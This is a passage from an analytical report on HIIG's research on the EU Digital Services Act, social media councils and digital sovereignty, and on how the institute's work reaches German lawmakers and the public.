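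Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU have the strictest duties. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. For example, a video platform that finds its recommendations spread false claims about polling dates might change how it ranks videos containing those claims.

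The Act describes systemic risk only vaguely, leaving companies to define it in detail. In HIIG's *Cards on the table* (2026), Daniel Pothmann adds that it is still unclear whether a service must cause a harm or need only make it worse.

The DSA Research Network studies how the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) works in practice. HIIG runs it with HBI and the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, and Stiftung Mercator is funding it from January 2024 to December 2026. According to HIIG's *DSA research network*, the project aims to recommend reforms well before the EU's own reviews.

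#### What the network found about disinformation

The network's most substantial publication on disinformation is a review of research that a team from HIIG, HBI and the University of Bremen wrote for the Bundesnetzagentur, which coordinates DSA enforcement in Germany. *Gesellschaftliche Auswirkungen systemischer Risiken* (Watolla, Zerrer et al., 2025) defines disinformation as demonstrably false or misleading information that is spread deliberately for political or economic ends and could harm society.

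The review's main point is that whether a campaign exists, whether people see it and whether it affects them are separate questions. Large campaigns certainly exist, such as the Russian "Doppelgänger" operation, which cloned the websites of real news organisations. But the review found hardly any studies that measured how many people saw disinformation or whether it changed their votes. Public alarm can itself do damage, since the belief that disinformation is everywhere lowers trust in institutions.

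Disinformation may still be harmful, but the finding exposes a weakness in the risk duty. Without data on exposure, platforms and regulators can hardly show whether a countermeasure worked. In HIIG's *Debunking assumptions about disinformation* (2025), Ann-Kathrin Watolla hoped that the DSA's rules on access to platform data would help, but was sceptical of training people to spot AI-generated fakes. About 40 percent of participants in the studies under review could not recognise deepfakes, many overrated their own ability, and the fakes keep improving.

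#### What it found about enforcement

Jella Ohnesorge examined the 2024 transparency reports of seven large platforms for HIIG's *Counting without accountability?* (2025). Facebook listed official orders against illegal content by country in one table and by type of content in another, so readers could not work out how many terrorism orders came from Italy. It also filed about 45 percent of its 248,748 user notices under "other illegal content". Snapchat received 82,011 notices about possible false information in six months and in response deleted 106 items, warned 255 accounts and locked 12. Ohnesorge called the number of actions absurdly low. The low number could be due to neglect or to the fact that false statements are often legal, and Snapchat's report doesn't show which.

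Ohnesorge also found that platforms check every complaint against their own rules first. If a post breaks those rules and the platform removes it worldwide, nobody examines whether it was illegal. This lack of legal review also made NetzDG hard to evaluate.

The European Commission responds that its new reporting template makes it easy to compare platforms, for instance on how often they act against scams. The template does fix the mismatched categories, but as Ohnesorge points out, platforms still have to report only the number of items they moderated, not what they did with them or why.

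Reporting by the European Board for Digital Services, on which national regulators sit, has similar faults. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) criticised the Board's first annual risk report for mostly compiling what others had said, covering only past harms and not judging whether any countermeasure was effective. The Board again declined to single out good practices in its second report, quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, but said future editions would aim to do so.

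The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has been more forceful. It fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 and AliExpress 550 million in July 2026, the latter for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. If that is right, it supports the network's complaint that companies can file reports year after year without much consequence. The case also shows that the duty can be enforced, though slowly, as the investigation began in April 2024.

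Fines alone may not change much. In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) puts Meta's revenue at 650 million dollars a day, so a penalty the size of AliExpress's would cost it roughly one day's revenue. Chapman wants the Commission to specify design changes and have independent monitors check them.

#### The charge of censorship

American politicians, Elon Musk and parts of the European right have attacked the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a censorship law. Kettemann and Schulz replied in July 2026 in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power*. They argue that censorship in German law means state control before publication, which the DSA does not include. Its "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first, cannot delete anything. The Act's real innovation is that users can challenge a platform's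 decisions.

The record of fines supports them. HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* lists the grounds in that case as misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and poor data access for researchers. None of these grounds involves an opinion that X refused to delete.

Their definition of censorship settles less than they suggest, though, because it excludes any law on removing posts after publication, however harsh. The critics' better argument is about indirect pressure, and Kettemann and Schulz concede much of it. They accept that platforms may delete too much for fear of sanctions, and that risk management could let companies, auditors and authorities decide which speech is acceptable. Yet they also call excessive removal evidence of private power, when by their own account laws that punish only one kind of mistake help to cause it. Schulz had blamed NetzDG for excessive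 removal too. They propose that national regulators tell platforms that careless removal can itself be a systemic risk.

Wrongful moderation is common. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions within the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them. The contested decisions included account suspensions and reduced visibility as well as removals. The reversals show that the right to complain has practical value, but they do not give the overall error rate, because users contest only some decisions.

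#### Before the 2027 review

The EU is due to evaluate the DSA in 2027. At the network's April 2026 meeting, participants thought the Commission was playing down the evaluation, and most organisations in the network were not actively preparing for it. This is awkward for a project that set out to propose reforms early and whose funding ends in December 2026.

The network scheduled a symposium in Berlin for 3 and 4 December 2026. The programme in HIIG's *Making EU Digital Law Work* (2026) opens with the events of July 2026 in Ceuta, a Spanish territory on the Moroccan coast. Tens of thousands of people tried to cross the border as false reports that it was open spread on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook within hours. An annual risk assessment is of little use when false reports spread that fast. The DSA lets the Commission demand emergency measures, but only after the Board recommends it. Other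 sessions cover how the national regulators of Germany, Poland and the Netherlands compare, and what Ukraine needs to adopt similar rules. HIIG has not yet published results.

### Platform://Democracy and social media councils

Under the DSA, users can contest how a platform applies its rules, but they have no say in writing them. Platform://Democracy examined whether social media councils could give users that say. HIIG ran the project with HBI and the University of Innsbruck, again with money from Stiftung Mercator. Research groups covered Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe, and the team published its findings in 2023.

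Models for such councils differ mainly in who appoints the members and whether the platform must obey them:

- Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, but its advice on Meta's general rules is not binding.
- Advisory councils, such as TikTok's regional ones, give a company expert advice that it can ignore.
- A council on the model of a press council would hear complaints about several platforms. The free-speech organisation Article 19 has proposed one based on human rights standards.
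- German broadcasting councils, in which churches, unions and other groups supervise public broadcasters, offer a model for representing society at large.

The researchers recommended no single design for the whole world. A council that protects speech in a country with independent courts could serve the government in a country without them. The researchers wanted councils to have diverse members and to supplement laws and courts. They also warned that companies might use councils to look accountable while changing little.

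Legitimacy remains an open question under every model. Users do not elect the council members, and whoever chooses which groups get a seat holds much of the power. A worldwide council would also have to represent people who disagree deeply about blasphemy, nudity or insults to politicians.

Cost is another obstacle. Meta gave its Oversight Board 130 million dollars at the start, and in 2021 the board decided about 20 cases out of more than a million appeals, although cases chosen as precedents can influence many others. A small platform could not afford such a body. Sharing one council among several companies would cut the cost, if they accepted common standards.

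A company that creates a council can usually abolish it. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. A legal duty to maintain a council would prevent this, but it would also let the state help design a body that judges speech. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by not requiring councils. It lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, but that body's decision does not bind the platform, and the platform still writes its own rules.

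## How HIIG's research reaches lawmakers and the public

HIIG's directors advise governments and parliaments, its journal and fellowships connect it with other scholars, and its talks and blog are open to anyone. It is easy to find out who received the institute's work through each of these routes, but much harder to find a rule or practice that changed because of it.

### The inquiry commission on the internet

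In March 2010 the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, set up an inquiry commission on the internet and digital society. Seventeen members of parliament and seventeen outside experts worked in twelve project groups, each of which wrote a report. Two of the experts, Jeanette Hofmann and Wolfgang Schulz, became founding directors of HIIG midway through the commission's work. The Greens had nominated Hofmann, and the Social Democrats had nominated Schulz, although Schulz belonged to no party.

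Both gave interviews for the German Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013). Hofmann was deputy chair of the copyright group, which wanted an expert study on questions that existing research had left open. The commission unanimously approved the study and put it out to tender, but reversed its vote two meetings after approving it. According to Hofmann, the decision to reverse the vote came from outside the commission, and some members voted against their own convictions on this and other occasions.

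The experts had more success with open access, which means making research free to read online. The Greens at first disagreed among themselves, but the project group on education and research reached a unanimous position. Later in 2013 the Bundestag gave researchers the right to put their journal articles online a year after publication if the research was mostly publicly funded. Research organisations had demanded this for years, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

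The effect of the commission's call for a permanent parliamentary committee on the internet is easier to trace. The commission's chair, Axel Fischer, considered this call one of its most important results, and Schulz and Hofmann hoped such a committee would continue the commission's work. In February 2014 the newly elected Bundestag set up a Committee on the Digital Agenda. It had little power at first, because other committees kept the lead on most digital bills, but parliament has had a digital committee ever since.

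The commission clearly contributed to this change. HIIG's part was smaller, since its directors held two of the 34 seats and had joined before the institute existed. Hofmann thought the Pirate Party's electoral success had probably done more than the commission to move internet policy up the agenda.

The Social Democrats relied increasingly on Schulz's expertise, and Hofmann warned that the more politicians draw on scholars, the more often others accuse those scholars of taking sides.

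### The Third Engagement Report

HIIG was more directly involved in the Third Engagement Report. Once in each parliamentary term, the federal government must submit an independent report on voluntary work. For the third, the family ministry appointed nine experts with Hofmann as chair. They began in November 2018 and delivered the report in January 2020. HIIG housed the project office, which Theresa Züger directed, and HIIG staff helped write the report. HIIG's *The Third Engagement Report* lists a chapter by Lorenz Grünewald-Schukalla and two of the experts on how associations and foundations use digital technology.

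Interviewers for the commission questioned 1,006 people aged 14 to 27. *Third Civic Engagement Report*, the official English summary by Hofmann, Züger and colleagues, reports that 63.7 percent had worked for a social cause in the previous twelve months. Of these, 43.2 percent did at least some of that work through digital media. Clubs and associations were still the most common setting, so digital engagement had supplemented the older forms without replacing them. Social inequality also persisted online, as pupils at academic secondary schools were more likely to volunteer digitally than those at other schools.

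The commission concluded that there were no grounds for treating digital volunteering as inferior, and that established organisations should value and use the experience young people gain from it. In its response, printed with the report in Bundesregierung's *Dritter Engagementbericht* (2020), the government addresses the recognition of digital volunteering under a separate heading and promises to consider the findings in future policy. It also warns that its silence on a recommendation means neither agreement nor refusal, and that any new measure must fit within existing budgets.

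In February 2021 Martin Emmer, a member of the commission, drew on its work in written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in North Rhine-Westphalia (Emmer, 2021, in *Fragen zur Anhörung „Herausforderungen für bürgerschaftliches Engagement“*). Another member, Wibke Riekmann, presented the main theses to youth organisations, according to *Forum*, a record of the discussion by the German youth welfare association AGJ. In December 2024 the government sent parliament its next document under the same reporting duty, Deutscher Bundestag (2024), which includes a section on recognising and supporting digital engagement.

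So the recommendation stayed on the government's agenda for nearly five years. The government still had to discuss recognition in 2024, which suggests that the first report had not settled the matter. The available evidence does not link the recommendation to a particular grant or legal change.

In 2019, before the experts had finished their report, the cabinet approved a bill to create a national foundation for volunteering, which supports organisations with digital technology, among other things. The Bundestag passed the bill only weeks after the experts delivered their report, but this timing is not evidence that the report influenced lawmakers.

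### Advice without a published result

Many of HIIG's contacts with officials are much less well documented. On 3 November 2025, Schulz and managing director Karina Preiß met Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs, at the Weizenbaum Institute. A network of German institutes for digitalisation research had arranged the meeting. HIIG's research report for 2025 lists it twice, once as a "hearing" and once as a "conversation", and mentions no outcome. The meeting shows little more than that the minister's office considers HIIG and its peers worth hearing.

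The same report lists dozens of other invitations. Matthias Kettemann spoke on law and disinformation for the Foreign Office, and Schulz advised a media committee of the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament. In August 2025 HIIG hosted an advisory office of the Shanghai city government to discuss digital governance and AI at work. Hofmann has sat on advisory bodies on various subjects, including spatial planning (transmediale's *Jeanette Hofmann*). She also belongs to a standing committee on digital society at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences (Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*). Advisers can influence a decision in such meetings, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they did. Schulz's work for the Council of Europe is easier to assess because it ended in a published text.

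### Digital sovereignty

Scholars and officials also pick up ideas from each other outside formal advice. One example is "digital sovereignty", which broadly means being able to make one's own decisions about digital technology without depending on a supplier or foreign government one cannot control.

Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel analysed the term "digital sovereignty" in a 2020 article in HIIG's journal, *Internet Policy Review*. They distinguished three claims that politicians often combine: that a state should control the networks and data on its territory, that an economy should not depend on foreign companies, and that individuals should be able to decide for themselves how they use technology. They concluded that the term serves mainly to justify policies and has little fixed legal meaning. Pohle (not to be confused with HIIG's Jörg Pohle) works at the WZB in the research group that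 Hofmann heads. HIIG's role was to publish the article, which is part of a series on basic concepts of the digital society that HIIG researchers edit.

HIIG's INCA project, which studies the power of large platforms, found that these platforms grew in Europe partly through partnerships with European governments. If so, governments that now want independence from the platforms helped to create their own reliance on them. Alina Kontareva, who works on the project, also studies how China, Russia and India have built alternatives to Google's Android. In the Engagement Report, which bears on the third claim, Hofmann and the other experts argued that designing digital infrastructure is a task for society as a whole, and pointed to volunteers who develop open-source alternatives to commercial services. The government agreed that the task does not belong to the state and business alone.

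In German and EU policy, "digital sovereignty" now mostly concerns what governments buy and from whom. In 2022 Germany founded a state-owned centre for the digital sovereignty of public administration, which offers authorities an open-source office suite. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring cloud providers on criteria such as their supply chains and their exposure to foreign law. A month later Germany and France held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin, where EU governments backed a non-binding declaration.

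The case for such policies is that dependence on a provider can be used against an institution. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but an institution that can switch providers is less vulnerable to such disputes.

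Critics object that European replacements may cost more and do less, and that the slogan can disguise protectionism. Authoritarian governments also invoke sovereignty to justify censorship. The three claims can also conflict. A state that moves its citizens' data to servers it controls becomes more independent of foreign companies, but the citizens may have less protection from their own government. The Commission's framework does not address this, because it measures the independence of the public body that buys the service.

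German politicians took up the idea of digital sovereignty after Edward Snowden exposed American mass surveillance in 2013. Seven years later, Pohle and Thiel published an article that sorted out what politicians meant by it. Pohle has since appeared as an expert at a public hearing of the German Bundestag, but German and EU policy still tends to blur the distinctions. In November 2025, Hofmann joined a panel at a conference on digital sovereignty and the media, held at Google's Berlin office.

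### The journal, the network and the fellows

HIIG reaches other scholars most regularly through *Internet Policy Review*, a peer-reviewed, free-to-read journal that publishes about 50 articles a year. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), a research institute in Bochum, became co-publisher and provided a deputy editor and two editorial assistants in 2025, the pilot year of the partnership. The larger team did not publish more papers, because submissions rose steeply and the editors had to reject many more without review. The editors also expanded the opinion section to respond faster to current policy.

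HIIG cites a ranking that places the journal among the top 50 in communication research. The ranking is good evidence that scholars read and cite the journal, but it doesn't measure whether officials do. HIIG now runs the journal with CAIS rather than alone, which matters because of the earlier charge that Google's money backed the journal.

HIIG's international ties date from October 2011, when scholars discussed its first research agenda at a symposium in Berlin. HIIG then helped found the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the Oxford Internet Institute and others, and it runs the network's European hub. It has also designed two short courses in digital skills for students outside science and engineering, with partners in Bangladesh, India and Vietnam and money from Germany's development agency GIZ. A third course, for university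 staff, followed. These courses could change what universities teach, but HIIG has not published figures on how many people completed them.

People also carry research out of the institute. In 2025, three of its early-career researchers submitted or defended doctoral theses, and it had four fellows and three visiting scholars. One fellow, Can Şimşek, was also helping UNESCO assess how prepared Türkiye is to apply UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. Another, Aleksandra Wójtowicz, analyses EU digital policy at the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Such people may use ideas from HIIG in their other work, but they also draw on their own expertise, so it would be hard to tell which of their advice came from the institute.

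### Research on how science reaches society

Knowledge and Society, one of HIIG's long-term programmes until 2025, studied the link between research and the public. Its work on open access continued a subject from the inquiry commission. The researchers drew up a blueprint for "diamond" open access, in which neither readers nor authors pay, and libraries, funders and scholarly societies share the work and the cost. This model is hard to fund because libraries are used to paying for subscriptions and have no settled way to pay for something that is free to everyone.

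The programme also dealt with hostility towards researchers, which ranges from hate speech to political pressure on universities. Its researchers concluded that institutions should offer legal, psychological and communications support to those under attack. They trained researchers at a summer school and taught communications staff to train others. This could make a practical difference, but to find out, one would have to ask participants later whether their universities had set up such support.

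### Talks, a blog and an escape game

HIIG's best-known public event series is the Digitaler Salon, a monthly discussion with experts that it has held since 2012 and also streams online. The eleven editions in 2025 covered subjects from humanitarian aid to deepfake pornography. Since 2017, HIIG and the Federal Agency for Civic Education have invited well-known thinkers such as Manuel Castells and Shoshana Zuboff to speak in the lecture series Making Sense of the Digital Society.

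Researchers explain their work in plain language on the Digital Society Blog. For example, *Getting Involved. The Impact of Digitalisation on Civic Engagement* (Haas, 2020) presents the Engagement Report as an interview. In the escape game Human in the Loop, players work out when a person should decide and when a machine should. HIIG took the game to the re:publica conference and a radio station's park festival in 2025.

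HIIG's website had about 200,000 visits that year, and its blog newsletter has 8,207 subscribers. Journalists also seek out its researchers. Around the time of the German election in February 2025, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* quoted Sami Nenno, an HIIG associate, on how Elon Musk used X to promote the far-right AfD.

### Reach and influence

These figures describe reach, and so do HIIG's own criteria for success. The criteria, which its advisory board approved, cover grant applications, publications, lectures, fellows, press coverage and invitations, but not whether a rule or practice changed.

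HIIG claims in its research report that the groups it aimed at have "widely" adopted its codes of conduct, guidelines and escape games. It does not name a platform that has adopted its code for content moderation, which its researchers presented to regulators and the press only in November 2025. Its handbook on data governance is more likely to be used, since HIIG presented it to a working group of the federal and state governments' IT council and to the data labs of the federal ministries. But there would be evidence that the handbook works only if a city managed its data differently after receiving it.

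The clearest practical result comes from research on privacy. In autumn 2025 the federal data protection commissioner recognised Germany's first official "cookie manager", a tool that remembers a user's tracking choices so that websites need not keep asking. Max von Grafenstein, an HIIG associate, developed it from research on consent. Websites are free to ignore the tool, so users may not notice any difference.

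The evidence supports two modest claims of influence: HIIG's directors helped make the case for a digital committee in the Bundestag, and research by one of its associates led to an officially recognised tool. It does not support crediting HIIG with Germany's policy on digital sovereignty or its support for digital volunteering, though HIIG's researchers contributed to both debates.
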